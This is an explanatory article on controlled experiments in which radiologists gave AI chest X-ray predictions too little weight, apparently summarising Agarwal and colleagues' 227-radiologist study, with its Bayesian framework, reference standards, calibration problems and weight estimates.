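# Radiologists underweighting AI predictions in controlled diagnostic experiments

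## What it means to underweight an AI prediction

Underweighting an AI prediction means shifting one's own judgement toward it by less than the evidence justifies. Much of the research on this comes from radiology. In controlled experiments, mostly on chest X-rays, radiologists who saw an AI's probability of disease improved less than they would have by combining it correctly with their own reading. Economists call this automation neglect, which means giving the AI's evidence less weight than one's own. Automation bias means giving the AI's evidence more weight than one's own, although in medical papers the term is often used more loosely for any case in which a clinician follows wrong AI advice.

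Underweighting matters in practice because most AI products in radiology assist a radiologist rather than work alone. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) report in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that 55 companies offered 119 products in 2020. Their experiment with 227 radiologists provides the fullest evidence on how well such assistance works.

### Reading a chest X-ray, with and without AI

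A radiologist examines an image at the request of the treating doctor and reports which abnormalities it shows. The image alone is often not enough to identify an abnormality. For example, a white patch on the lung can be fluid, pus or blood. If the patient has had a persistent cough, the patch is probably pus from pneumonia, but without a cough, cancer becomes more likely. Radiologists therefore also use the clinical history, which consists of the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The quality of these histories varies widely. Among the cases Agarwal and colleagues used, one doctor's note is the single word "Trauma", while another describes a stomach disorder, a day of vomiting and three suspected emergencies.

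The AI in the experiment, CheXpert, is a neural network that researchers at Stanford trained on 224,316 chest X-rays from 65,240 patients. Its only input is the image, and it returns a probability for each finding on a list, for example 80% for airspace opacity (a whitened area of lung). The radiologist still has to decide how much that 80% should change their own opinion, and whether the patient needs treatment or follow-up.

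### How a reader study scores people and machines

In a reader study, clinicians interpret past cases under set conditions and researchers score their answers. A reading is assisted if the clinician can see the AI's prediction and unassisted otherwise. In *Effects of a comprehensive brain computed tomography deep learning model*, for instance, 32 radiologists each read 2,848 brain scans unassisted and rated how confident they were that each of 214 possible findings was present. After a washout, a pause long enough for memories of the cases to fade, they read the same scans again with the AI's output.

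Scoring accuracy requires a reference standard, the answer that counts as correct. For some diseases, a laboratory test or the later course of the illness can provide it. Chest findings are harder to verify. Only imaging, chest surgery or an autopsy can establish that a heart is enlarged, and doctors tend to order further tests for patients whom a radiologist has already flagged, so the results come from a skewed sample. Agarwal and colleagues instead asked five chest specialists for their probabilities on every case and counted a finding as present when the average exceeded 50%. They call the result the diagnostic standard. "Accuracy" in their experiment means agreement with this panel, so a radiologist who was right where the panel was wrong would be scored as less accurate.

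The most common score is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that the reader or the AI gave a higher probability of disease to a randomly chosen patient with the disease than to a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.0. The AUROC can be used to compare people and programs directly on the same images, and the programs do not always score higher. In *An International Non-Inferiority Study for the Benchmarking of AI*, 204 radiologists reached 0.96 on a mixed set of chest and breast images, against 0.87 for eight commercial AI products.

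AUROC depends only on the order of the probabilities. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 leaves its AUROC unchanged, but even a woman at extreme risk would then appear not to need major surgery. The division destroys the model's calibration, which is the agreement between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, findings to which it assigns a 30% probability are present 30% of the time. A radiologist deciding how far to move toward an AI's probability needs both good ranking and good calibration, because ranking alone doesn't show how large the move should be.

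Some reader studies also use a simpler measure, the distance between the reported probability and the reference answer of 0 or 1. A radiologist who reports 30% for a finding that the experts judged present is off by 0.7.

### The rule for combining two opinions

Bayes' theorem gives the correct way to combine evidence, and it is easiest to state in odds. The odds of a disease are its probability p divided by 1 − p, so a probability of 20% corresponds to odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. A likelihood ratio measures the strength of new evidence. *Likelihood ratios* defines it as the probability of a test result in a patient with the disease divided by the probability of the same result in a person without it. A ratio of 6 means the result is six times as probable when the disease is present, and a ratio of 1 means the result carries no information. Under Bayes' theorem, the new odds equal the old odds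 multiplied by the likelihood ratio.

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The logarithm of the odds is the log-odds, and on this scale the rule for a radiologist who sees an AI prediction is:

log-odds with the AI = log-odds from one's own reading + log of the AI's likelihood ratio, given what the reader already knows

Suppose a radiologist looks at an X-ray and puts the probability of a finding at 20%. The radiologist then sees the AI's result, which, given everything already taken from the image and the history, is six times as probable if the finding is present as if it is absent. The odds rise from 0.25 to 0.25 × 6 = 1.5, a probability of 60%. In natural logarithms, the same update adds 1.79 to −1.39, giving 0.41 (after rounding).

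Now let the radiologist give the AI only about a quarter of its due weight. On the log-odds scale this means multiplying the AI's contribution by a fraction, which in terms of odds is the same as raising the likelihood ratio to a power. With a weight of 0.26 the ratio shrinks from 6 to 6^0.26, about 1.6. The odds rise only to 0.40, and the radiologist reports about 28%. (The figure of 0.26 is the weight that Agarwal and colleagues fitted to their radiologists, though they applied it to the AI's evidence taken by itself, before any allowance for what the reader already knew.)

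The difference between 28% and 60% can change what happens to the patient. If missing the finding is twice as bad as a false alarm, follow-up is worth ordering whenever the probability exceeds one third. A radiologist at 60%, who combined the evidence correctly, would order it, while one at 28%, who underweighted the AI, would decide against it, just as they would have without the AI.

The general form of the rule has two weights, b on the AI's evidence and d on the reader's own log-odds. Correct combination sets both to 1. Automation neglect is b smaller than d, and automation bias is b larger than d. The rule doesn't require people to discard their own opinion when the AI is the better judge. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on how people revise their beliefs after AI recommendations, reports that participants kept weight on their own first assessments even though the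 AI was often more accurate. Keeping some weight is right as long as the person knows something that the AI's output does not already reflect, but the experiment also found that participants got the relative weights wrong.

### Why two readings of one image overlap

The phrase "given what the reader already knows" matters in the rule because a test's likelihood ratio is not fixed. *Advancing diagnostic certainty in Alzheimer's disease* notes that it varies with the setting, the patient and the tests that came before. When an AI processes the same X-ray as the radiologist, the earlier test is the radiologist's own reading, and the radiologist's 20% may already reflect much of the information in the AI's prediction.

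*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the value of an AI's prediction depends on whether it draws on the same evidence as the doctor's. A disease affects one person in a thousand. A doctor and an AI each flag 70% of patients who have it and 1% of those who do not. One flag, from either, raises the probability of disease to only 6.5%. If the doctor and the AI draw on separate evidence, two flags raise it to 83.1%. If the AI's flag merely repeats the doctor's because both respond to the same shadow on the film, the probability stays at 6.5%. A doctor who mistakes that agreement for independent confirmation will put the probability at 83.1% and may well start treatment.

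Agarwal and colleagues call this mistake signal dependence neglect. The radiologist treats the AI's prediction and their own reading as independent evidence, although both come from the same image. For example, suppose a finding is present in 15% of patients, and a radiologist estimates its probability at 80% after looking at the film, while the AI predicts 40%. On its own, the AI's prediction counts in favour of the finding because it is well above the 15% prevalence. But when the radiologist already has a strong impression from the same film, a prediction as low as 40% can be a reason for doubt. In that case, a radiologist who ignores the overlap will raise their estimate when they should lower it.

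In practice, the AI's information overlaps largely but not completely with the radiologist's. Amin and colleagues measure this overlap as the share of the AI's information that the human already has, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). Their example of a value near 1 is an AI that summarises the same X-ray an expert is reading. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared how well five image models and radiologists' written reports on the same chest X-rays predicted the results of two blood tests. Every model added information to the reports, and vice versa. In breast imaging, *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography* found that Singapore radiologists and an AI agreed on 81 to 84% of readings. Where consultants and the AI disagreed, the AI was right in 174 readings and the consultants in 145. A good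 combination of radiologist and AI could therefore have improved on either alone.

### Ignoring, moving too little and not gaining

Discussions of these experiments often confuse the claims that radiologists ignore the AI, that they move toward its prediction too little, and that it does not make them more accurate. Each claim requires a different comparison. To test the first, researchers compare radiologists' probabilities with and without the AI prediction. To test the second, they compare those probabilities with the Bayesian benchmark, the probability radiologists would reach by correctly combining the prediction with their own information. To test the third, they measure accuracy against the reference standard.

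A reader can ignore the AI's prediction without underweighting it. If the prediction adds no information beyond what the reader has already seen, its likelihood ratio is 1 and the benchmark is the reader's own probability, so the reader should not change their estimate. The prediction does not help such a reader, but they may still score better in assisted reading if having the AI there prompts them to look at the film more carefully.

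Underweighting an AI prediction reduces its benefit but does not necessarily eliminate it. The radiologist who went from 20% to 28% did not ignore the AI, but moved too little. The finding is present in 60% of cases like this one, so 28% is a better estimate than 20%, even though it covers only 8 of the 40 percentage points between 20% and 60%.

Average accuracy can also stay the same when readers give the AI its full weight. If they neglect the overlap, they will overshoot on some cases and improve on others, and the two effects can cancel. An unchanged average is therefore weak evidence that anyone disregarded the AI. In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, the gap between the radiologists' probabilities and the AI's shrank by 18.3% when the radiologists could see the AI's prediction, but their average accuracy did not improve. For those radiologists, the first claim is false and the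 third is true, while judging the second requires an estimate of the benchmark.

When decisions are yes-or-no, people can also side with the AI at the right rate but on the wrong cases. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) separate the rate from the choice of cases in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. In the Singapore data, the AI was right in 174 of the 319 disagreements. A consultant who deferred to it in 174 of them could have been correct on all 319 readings or on as few as 29, depending on which 174 they chose.

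### Why harm from AI assistance is informative

A person who combines evidence correctly never does worse on average with more of it, because they can ignore new information unless using it improves the expected result. A wrong prediction can still mislead them on a single patient. The guarantee on averages assumes that they know how reliable each source is and how much the two overlap, which Amin and colleagues consider far beyond what people know in most real settings.

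For a radiologist who makes good use of their own information, the improvement from AI assistance equals the value of what the AI adds to that information, minus the loss from combining the two badly. The value of what the AI adds cannot be negative. If accuracy stays the same, either the AI had little to add or poor combination cancelled out what it did add. If accuracy falls by too much to be chance, and the AI has not distracted the radiologist from the film, then the loss from poor combination was larger than the value of what the AI added.

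Agarwal and colleagues prove that underweighting an AI prediction does no harm by itself, provided that readers keep full weight on their own reading and allow correctly for its overlap with the AI's prediction. The reader's probability then moves in the right direction but not far enough. If it still moves enough to change the decision about follow-up, the correct probability, which lies further in the same direction, would have changed the decision too. Overweighting can do harm, and so can signal dependence neglect, which means counting evidence shared with the AI twice. In the model that Amin and colleagues analyse, a reader who makes this second error can do worse with a weak AI than with none, and at moderate overlap this remains true until the AI is accurate enough to make up for the double counting. So if radiologists get worse on some identifiable group of cases when they see the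 AI's prediction, underweighting cannot be the whole explanation.

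## The experiment with 227 radiologists

Agarwal and colleagues tested what an AI prediction adds to a radiologist's reading by independently varying whether the radiologist could see the prediction and whether they could see the clinical history. This gave four conditions: the X-ray alone, with the history, with the AI's predictions, or with both. The history is a useful comparison because the AI never received it. In June 2023, Agarwal and colleagues reported that the AI was more accurate than almost two-thirds of the radiologists. They changed this figure to 78% in the 12 August 2026 version of the paper.

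### Cases and radiologists

All 324 cases came from Stanford's hospital system. The researchers began with 500 patients who had no earlier chest X-ray, then left out children and poor-quality images. CheXpert had not been trained on any of the images.

Of the 227 radiologists, 194 worked through teleradiology companies, which read images remotely for US healthcare providers. The other 33 were staff radiologists at VinMec, a healthcare system in Vietnam. About 60% of the participants had used AI tools before. The researchers paid the companies between $7.50 and $13 per case, and the VinMec radiologists took part without payment.

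Radiologists might take less care over old cases than over their own patients. To check this, the researchers compared the participants with the radiologists who had originally reported on the same patients at Stanford. They used a program to turn the original reports into yes-or-no labels, and converted the participants' probabilities into the same labels with a 50% cutoff. Each group disagreed with the reference standard on 19.4% of the findings.

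For each finding, participants gave a probability on a slider from 0 to 100%. Labels divided the slider into six ranges, such as "Unlikely" for 30 to 50% and "Possible" for 50 to 70%. Unless they had ruled the finding out, they also decided whether to recommend treatment or follow-up, as if they were the treating doctor. The form covered more than 100 findings, arranged from general to specific. The main analysis uses the two general findings for which CheXpert supplied a prediction, airspace opacity and cardiomediastinal abnormality (an abnormality of the heart or of the space between the lungs). Participants completed 20,960 readings, giving 41,920 probabilities for these two findings.

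### Three ways of ordering the readings

The most direct way to measure the effect of AI assistance is to have one radiologist read the same X-ray with and without it, but memory of the first reading may affect the second. Comparing different radiologists avoids this problem, but radiologists differ so much in skill that this would have required a much larger and more expensive sample. The researchers combined three designs, each with a different weakness.

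In the no-repeat design, 159 radiologists each read 60 patients, 15 in each condition, with the conditions in random order. No radiologist saw the same patient twice, so memory of an earlier reading can't affect the averages. But the design can't show how an individual radiologist's probability for a given patient changes when the AI's prediction appears.

In the washout design, the 33 VinMec radiologists read the same 60 patient cases in all four conditions, over four sessions at least two weeks apart. Because the radiologists might have remembered AI predictions from an earlier session, the researchers tested whether predictions shown in the first session still shifted readings toward the AI in the second. They found that only predictions shown in the current session affected the readings.

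In the second-look design, 35 radiologists read 50 patient cases without the AI and then read the same 50 with it. Because the unassisted reading came first, memory of the AI's predictions could not have affected it. But if their answers changed, the reason could be either the AI or the second look at the film.

### Training, the bonus and the expert panel

Before starting, participants read instructions, watched a video and looked at 50 example X-rays with the AI's output. The instructions described the AI as performing at or near expert level and included charts of its accuracy and AUROC for each finding. Participants then had to correctly answer a set of true-or-false questions, including one on whether the AI used the clinical history. In the no-repeat design, they also read eight practice cases (Moehring, Kutwal and colleagues, 2025, *A Dataset for Understanding Radiologist-Artificial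 Intelligence Collaboration*). In a survey at the end, only 16% of participants considered the AI inaccurate, so general distrust is unlikely to explain the results.

Some randomly chosen participants in the no-repeat and second-look designs could win a $120 bonus for accuracy. Their chance of winning fell as the average squared distance between the probabilities they reported and the reference standard grew. Under this rule, participants do best by reporting the probability they believe, and they were told this in the instructions.

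The five chest specialists who supplied the reference standard worked at Mount Sinai and had at least ten years of experience. Each read all 324 cases with the clinical history. In their pooled opinion, the two main findings were present in 14.7% of cases on average.

### The AI alone against radiologists without it

On the two main findings, CheXpert reached an AUROC of 0.85. It outscored 78% of the radiologists when they read without seeing its predictions.

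Individual scores are imprecise because each radiologist in the no-repeat design read only 15 patients in each condition. At a prevalence of 14.7%, that gives four or five positive answers for the two findings together. Three radiologists scored worse than guessing. Before ranking the radiologists, Agarwal and colleagues reduced the role of chance with shrinkage, a standard correction that moves each score toward the group average.

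The researchers also fitted a logistic regression to estimate how well the two sources could do together, predicting the reference answer from the radiologist's unassisted probability and the AI's prediction. The combination reached an AUROC of 0.88, higher than that of 86% of the radiologists. This means the unassisted readings contained some information that the AI lacked, but most radiologists would have gained more by matching the AI's own score than by improving from there to the combined score.

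The AI's rank also varied by finding. It scored above 89% of radiologists for atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue), 69% for each of the two main findings separately, and 54% for pleural effusion (fluid around the lung). It scored above fewer than half of radiologists on two findings, with 43% for pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) and 42% for oedema (fluid in the lung).

### The average effect of seeing the prediction

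When the radiologists saw only the X-ray, their probabilities differed from the AI's by 21.2 percentage points on average. Seeing the AI's prediction reduced this gap by 4.0 points, or about 18%.

The radiologists' error, measured as the distance from the reference answer, did not fall when they saw the AI's prediction. It averaged 0.226 with the X-ray alone, and the prediction changed it by +0.003 (standard error 0.004). This result is compatible with an improvement of up to about 0.005, or 2% of the baseline error, but not a much larger one. The clinical history reduced the error by 0.009, or 4%. Combining the history with the AI's prediction brought no additional benefit. Readings took about 4% longer when the prediction was shown.

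The result is the same for other groups of findings. *Human Experts and Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, 2022), the public registration of an experiment that matches the washout design, specified two main groups in advance: all findings, and all findings with an AI prediction. Across all three designs, the AI changed the error by −0.001 in the first group and by +0.001 in the second, each with a standard error of 0.001.

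Other ways of scoring the same readings are more favourable to AI assistance. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, converted each probability to a yes or no at a 50% threshold and counted how often it agreed with the expert panel on 15 findings. Agreement was 90.09% without the AI and 90.61% with it, or about one more correct answer in every 190.

Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, measured AUROC over the same 15 findings for 140 of the radiologists. They divided these radiologists into five groups by their unassisted AUROC on separate patients. In the three highest-scoring groups, assistance raised AUROC by 0.065, 0.022 and 0.033, with all three confidence intervals above zero. In the two lowest-scoring groups, the effect was too uncertain to tell whether assistance helped or hurt.

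These results can all be true because AUROC measures only the order of the probabilities, and rounding at 50% ignores any change that does not cross that threshold. Radiologists could therefore have become slightly better at telling diseased from healthy patients while their probabilities came no closer to the reference answers. The finding that AI assistance did not improve accuracy applies to the distance between probabilities and reference answers, not to every measure of performance.

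Scoring by distance also favours rounding small probabilities down to zero. Suppose a finding is present in 10% of a group of patients. A radiologist who reports 0% for all of them has an average error of 0.10, while one who reports the correct 10% has an average error of 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. A radiologist who correctly moves from 0% to 10% after seeing the AI's prediction will therefore appear to get worse.

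Agarwal and colleagues partly address this by recalibrating the radiologists' reports, replacing each reported probability with how often the finding was present when radiologists gave such reports. After this correction, the effect of the AI is zero to three decimal places, with a standard error of 0.003. However, they use the same conversion for assisted and unassisted readings, so if seeing the AI's predictions made radiologists report generally higher probabilities, the correction would not remove the increase.

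### Where the prediction helped and where it hurt

The average effect was about zero because gains on some cases offset losses on others. Agarwal and colleagues grouped the readings by the AI's prediction. When the predicted probability of a finding was below 20%, seeing it brought radiologists' assessments closer to the reference standard. When the prediction was in the middle of the scale, seeing it moved their assessments further from the standard, and their follow-up decisions also matched the standard less often. Predictions between 60 and 80% appeared to help, but there were too few such cases to be sure.

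The losses came from changes in the wrong direction, which underweighting alone cannot produce. When the AI predicted a probability between 20 and 60%, radiologists reported higher probabilities than they did without the AI, although correctly combining its prediction with their own information would have lowered them on average.

The rise in error is unlikely to come only from the way the distance measure favors extreme answers. Across all conditions, the radiologists' probabilities averaged 23%, well above the 14.7% prevalence, so as a group they did not need to raise them. The follow-up decisions are a useful second measure, but the researchers counted an unnecessary follow-up and a missed finding as equally wrong, while the median radiologist's choices implied that a missed finding was about twice as bad. This matters if the AI makes radiologists more cautious. Using the same data, Patel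 reports in *Impact of AI Assistance on Radiologist Follow-up Recommendations in Chest Radiography* that having the AI available increased the odds of a recommendation for treatment or follow-up.

Yu and colleagues examined how the AI's mistakes affected radiologists by comparing its predictions with the panel's average probability, which they used as the reference, on a scale from 0 to 100. When the AI was within 20 points of the panel, assistance reduced the radiologists' error by 0.7 points. When the AI was more than 80 points off, assistance increased their error by 16.8 points, although only 371 of the more than 170,000 readings in the analysis were in this group.

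The radiologists' error also varied with the direction of the AI's mistake. It rose by 2.9 points when the AI's prediction was 20 to 40 points too high, and fell by 2.7 points when the prediction was too low by the same amount. An AI prediction that is too low can help a radiologist whose own estimate is too high, because moving toward the AI brings that estimate down. Yu and colleagues caution that the AI's error is related to many other features of a case, so these comparisons do not show how radiologists reason.

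Agarwal and colleagues also grouped the readings by the radiologist's unassisted probability. The AI helped when the radiologist was uncertain and hurt when the radiologist was confident that the finding was absent. This evidence is weaker because of regression to the mean. Some very low probabilities are low partly by chance, so a second reading of the same X-ray tends to produce a higher probability even without the AI. Since most of these findings are absent, the higher probability counts as a larger error.

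Yu and colleagues demonstrate the problem in a related analysis of the same experiment. Radiologists with larger unassisted errors appeared to benefit more from AI when the researchers measured error and benefit on the same cases, but the relationship was no longer statistically significant when they used separate cases. Grouping by the AI's prediction avoids this problem because the AI gives the same prediction for a given X-ray at every reading, so the harm from middling predictions is the more reliable of the two results.

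The effect also differed between radiologists. On the two main findings, 48% of them improved with AI assistance. Yu and colleagues found that years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and previous use of AI tools did not reliably predict who would benefit.

### Results under other reference standards

All of these comparisons depend on the five specialists at Mount Sinai, so Agarwal and colleagues repeated the analysis with other reference standards. Some use the same panel's answers differently, and others replace the panel with the average of the other participants' unassisted readings, about 16 per case.

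In the table, the AI's rank is the share of unassisted radiologists whose AUROC was lower than the AI's. A negative change in error is an improvement. The AI's effect is measured on readings without the clinical history, and the history's effect is measured on readings without the AI. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Reference standard | AI's rank | Rank of AI and radiologist combined | Change in error from the AI | Change in error from the history |
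|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel average above 50% (main analysis) | 78% | 86% | +0.003 (0.004) | −0.009 (0.004) |
| Panel average above 30% | 78% | 90% | −0.001 (0.004) | −0.011 (0.004) |
| Panel average without rounding | – | – | −0.006 (0.003) | −0.007 (0.003) |
| Only cases where the panel average clearly differs from 50% | 61% | 62% | +0.007 (0.004) | −0.004 (0.004) |
| Other participants, reading with the history | 43% | 63% | +0.008 (0.004) | −0.014 (0.004) |
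| Other participants, reading the X-ray alone | 48% | 65% | +0.019 (0.004) | +0.003 (0.004) |

The AI outperforms most of the radiologists when measured against the panel, but it falls slightly below the middle of the group when measured against the other participants. The researchers describe its advantage as stable across most of the alternative standards, with two exceptions. They also note that the alternative yes-or-no standards agree with the main one in at least 88.9% of cases. But the two findings are absent in about 85% of cases, so a standard that declared them absent in every patient would agree with the panel almost as often.

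The experiment can't establish which reference is closer to the truth. The panel members are specialists, but there are more participants. The participants may share reading habits that make their assessments similar without making them correct. Even against the participants' standard, though, the combination of radiologist and AI ranks about 20 percentage points higher than the AI alone. The two sources therefore still complement each other, and the assisted radiologists missed a potential gain.

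No alternative shows a large average benefit from AI assistance. The most favourable result is a reduction in error of 0.006 from a baseline of 0.183, or about 3%. The least favourable is an increase of 0.019 from a baseline of 0.208, or about 9%, but its reference standard is partly circular because it comes from colleagues' readings of the X-ray alone, without AI. Anything that moves a radiologist away from those readings will therefore tend to count as an error, even if it brings the radiologist closer to the truth.

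The same circularity affects the estimated benefit of the clinical history. Seeing the history reduces the error by 0.014 when the reference comes from participants who also saw it, but has no clear effect when the reference comes from participants who did not. The Mount Sinai specialists saw the history too, which may contribute to its benefit in the main analysis. That benefit is also statistically indistinguishable from zero when the researchers keep only the clear cases or recalibrate the radiologists' reports. The evidence that the AI brings no large gain is therefore stronger than the evidence that the history helps.

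### The effect of paying for accuracy

The bonus did not make radiologists detectably more accurate, which suggests that lack of incentive was not why they made poor use of the AI. In the no-repeat and second-look designs, the bonus changed the effect of the AI on error by −0.002, with a standard error of 0.012. A joint test of the bonus across all four conditions also showed no significant difference (p = 0.95).

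The bonus may have made radiologists follow the AI more closely. Seeing the prediction moved their probabilities 3.3 percentage points closer to the AI's without the bonus and 5.4 points closer with it. This difference is significant when tested alone, but the joint test across the four conditions is not (p = 0.17). If the difference is real, the bonus led radiologists to follow the AI more closely without making them more accurate.

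The estimate is too imprecise to rule out a change in error of about 10% in either direction. The stake was a single $120 prize for the whole task, so the result does not show how radiologists would respond to the professional and legal consequences of a missed diagnosis.

### The AI's probabilities were probably too high

CheXpert ranked patients well, but the appendices suggest that its probabilities were not calibrated. In the no-repeat design, its average prediction was about 31%, but by the panel's standard, airspace opacity was present in about 16% of these cases and cardiomediastinal abnormality in about 13%.

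Agarwal and colleagues do not specify which findings the 31% covers, but it cannot be the average for the 13 findings that they pool elsewhere. Those findings have an average prevalence of 4.3%, and the radiologists' unassisted probabilities differ on average by 8.5 points from the reference and by 10.9 points from the AI's predictions. Even if every difference went in the same direction, the AI's average could not exceed 4.3 + 8.5 + 10.9 = 23.7%.

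An average of 31% fits the two main findings. If it refers to them, the AI's average prediction was about twice the frequency of disease. The average would be too high whichever findings it covers, since even the broad category "abnormal" applied to only 19% of cases. A strict panel would explain at most part of the gap. Counting a finding as present when the panel average exceeds 30%, instead of 50%, raises the prevalence of the main findings to only about 21%.

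Inflated predictions would help to explain why predictions in the middle of the scale were harmful. If the AI's numbers were about twice too high at every level, findings with a prediction of 40% would be present in about 19% of cases, hardly more than the average of 15%. A radiologist who believed the 40% would take it as a warning when it was almost no evidence of disease. The results of Yu and colleagues fit this account, since radiologists did worse when the AI's prediction was too high and often better when it was too low.

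The training did little to prepare participants for this. The charts of accuracy and AUROC did not show how often a finding was present when the AI gave it a probability of 40%. One true-or-false question described a prediction of 80% as meaning 80 cases out of 100. The radiologists could have noticed the inflation only by comparing the AI's output with their own reading of the images.

If poor calibration makes the AI's predictions too high, a radiologist should not adopt them unchanged, so moving only 18% closer to them is not in itself evidence of underweighting. Agarwal and colleagues instead estimate the weight that radiologists gave the AI after calculating from the data how often a finding was present at each level of the AI's prediction. Their benchmark therefore corrects for the inflation, but it assumes knowledge of the AI that the participants did not have.

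The researchers leave open whether the radiologists reasoned badly or reasoned well from a mistaken idea of what the AI's numbers meant. They recalibrated the radiologists' reports but not the AI's predictions, so the experiment cannot separate these explanations. Moehring and colleagues' published dataset includes the AI's prediction for each case, so other researchers can measure the AI's calibration. A new experiment would need to show radiologists corrected predictions to test whether those would have helped them.

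## How the radiologists combined the AI's prediction with their own reading

Agarwal and colleagues attribute the lack of benefit from AI assistance to two errors. The radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight, and they treated it as independent of their own reading although both came from the same film. The researchers based this conclusion on fitting an equation that the economist David Grether proposed in 1980 to describe how people depart from Bayes' theorem. The equation can represent each error separately, so it can be used to test whether one alone would explain what the radiologists did.

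### The equation

Grether's equation is the rule for combining two opinions, with a weight on each:

log-odds with the AI = b × log of the AI's likelihood ratio + d × log-odds from one's own reading + error

The left-hand side is the probability a radiologist gave for a finding when shown the AI's prediction, converted to log-odds. The own reading is the probability the same radiologist gave for the same finding and patient without the prediction. The error covers whatever the two weights don't explain, such as a detail the radiologist noticed on only one of the two occasions.

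There are two ways to calculate the AI's likelihood ratio. A radiologist who ignores the overlap compares the AI's prediction with the base rate, the frequency of the finding among all patients. If the finding is present in 15% of all patients but in 30% of those with this prediction, the odds rise from 0.18 to 0.43, a ratio of 2.4. A radiologist who allows for the overlap considers only patients whose films gave the same impression as the current patient's, and calculates how much the AI's prediction changes the odds among them. This second ratio can be larger or smaller than the first. It can also be below 1 when the first is above 1, which means that a prediction that raises the odds of the finding among all patients lowers them among patients whose films gave that impression.

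Combining the two sources correctly requires the second ratio, and using the first instead is signal dependence neglect. Automation neglect, which means giving the AI's prediction less weight than one's own reading (b smaller than d), can occur with either ratio. We compare b with d because a reader who sets both weights at 0.5 counts all evidence at half strength, which moves their estimates toward 50% but does not favour either source.

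### Estimating the weights from paired readings

The equation requires two readings of the same film by the same radiologist, one with the AI's prediction and one without. Only the washout and second-look designs provide such pairs, 11,420 in total from 68 radiologists for the two main findings. Because the log-odds of 0% and 100% are infinite, the researchers raised all probabilities below 5% to 5% and lowered those above 95% to 95%. A radiologist who moved from 0% to 4% after seeing the AI's prediction is therefore treated as not having moved.

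To find the correct combination, the researchers had to know how often a finding is present when, for example, a radiologist says 20% and the AI says 60%. They estimated this without assuming a formula, by training gradient-boosted trees, a machine-learning method that adds up many small decision trees, to predict the expert panel's answer from the unassisted probability, the AI's prediction and the identity of the radiologist. They divided the patients into 20 groups and made the predictions for each group with trees trained on the other 19, so that the method could not memorise a patient's answer. In the November 2025 version of the paper, Agarwal and colleagues used a random forest, a related method. The benchmark rests on fairly few positive cases, because the thousands of readings come from only 324 patients, and by the panel's standard each main finding is present in about 48 of them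 on average.

The method also assumes conditional independence, meaning that a radiologist's reported probabilities capture everything in their reading that is related to the AI's prediction, apart from the presence of the finding itself. This could fail if, for example, a radiologist notices a faint shadow, judges it harmless and reports 5%, the same number they would report for a clean film. If the same shadow raises the AI's prediction, the trees will count the increase as new information, although the radiologist already had it. One version of the analysis reduces this risk by including the radiologist's probabilities for the patient's other findings.

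If the reported probabilities leave out much of what radiologists see, the assumption fails. This would mainly distort the likelihood ratio that allows for overlap, because the ratio that ignores overlap uses only the AI's prediction and the base rate. The comparison between the two ratios would then be biased against the idea that radiologists allow for the overlap.

Noise in the readings also complicates the estimates. Without any help from an AI, a radiologist may say 20% today and 30% in two weeks, so the unassisted probability is an imperfect record of what they thought when they saw the AI's prediction. This noise usually makes the estimated weight on the radiologist's own opinion too small. The researchers corrected for it by using other radiologists' readings of the same film as instruments, which are substitute measurements that reflect what is on the film but do not share the first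 radiologist's noise. The correction changed the size of the estimates but not the qualitative conclusions.

### Three accounts of what the radiologists did

Agarwal and colleagues compared three accounts of how radiologists combine the AI's prediction with their own reading. In the first, radiologists treat the two as independent. In the second, they allow for the overlap between the two on the finding in question. In the third, they also use their own and the AI's probabilities for the patient's other findings.

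| Account | b (weight on the AI) | d (weight on own reading) | J-statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the overlap | 0.26 (0.02) | 0.88 (0.01) | 3.25 |
| Allows for the overlap on the same finding | 0.25 (0.02) | 1.00 (0.01) | 32.22 |
| Allows for the overlap and uses other findings | 0.53 (0.05) | 1.02 (0.01) | 29.27 |

The J-statistic measures how badly an account fits. If an account is right, its errors should be unrelated to the AI's prediction and to other radiologists' readings of the film, and the J-statistic should be small. The first account fits far better than the other two, and the difference is statistically significant in each case (p < 0.001). The second and third accounts don't differ significantly in fit.

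In the preferred account, the radiologists' own reading gets more than three times the weight of the AI's evidence. The AI also gets the smaller weight in the other accounts, so the radiologists underweighted it whichever account is right, though the amount varies by account. When the researchers repeated the analysis with a different statistical method, empirical likelihood, the first account again gave 0.26 and 0.88, but in the third account b, the weight on the AI, fell from 0.53 to −0.01. The third account, in which the radiologists allowed for the overlap, therefore provides no stable estimate of how much weight they gave the AI.

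The first account also fits best for other groups of findings. For all findings with an AI prediction, its J-statistic is 7.36, compared with about 32 for the other accounts, and its estimates are 0.26 for b and 1.07 for d. For the overall judgement of whether an X-ray is abnormal, its J-statistic is 2.97, compared with 7.22 for the next-best account.

When the AI predicted a probability of 20 to 60%, the radiologists' own probabilities rose. The first account does better because it reproduces this rise, whereas the third implies a fall.

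### What each error can do on its own

Agarwal and colleagues prove two propositions about these errors. The first shows that underweighting alone is harmless. For example, a radiologist who orders follow-up above a probability of one third (−0.69 in log-odds) and whose own reading is 20% (−1.39) needs another 0.69 to cross the threshold. If they allow correctly for the overlap but give the AI's evidence only half its due weight, they will cross only when that evidence is worth at least 1.39. A radiologist who gave it full weight would then cross too.

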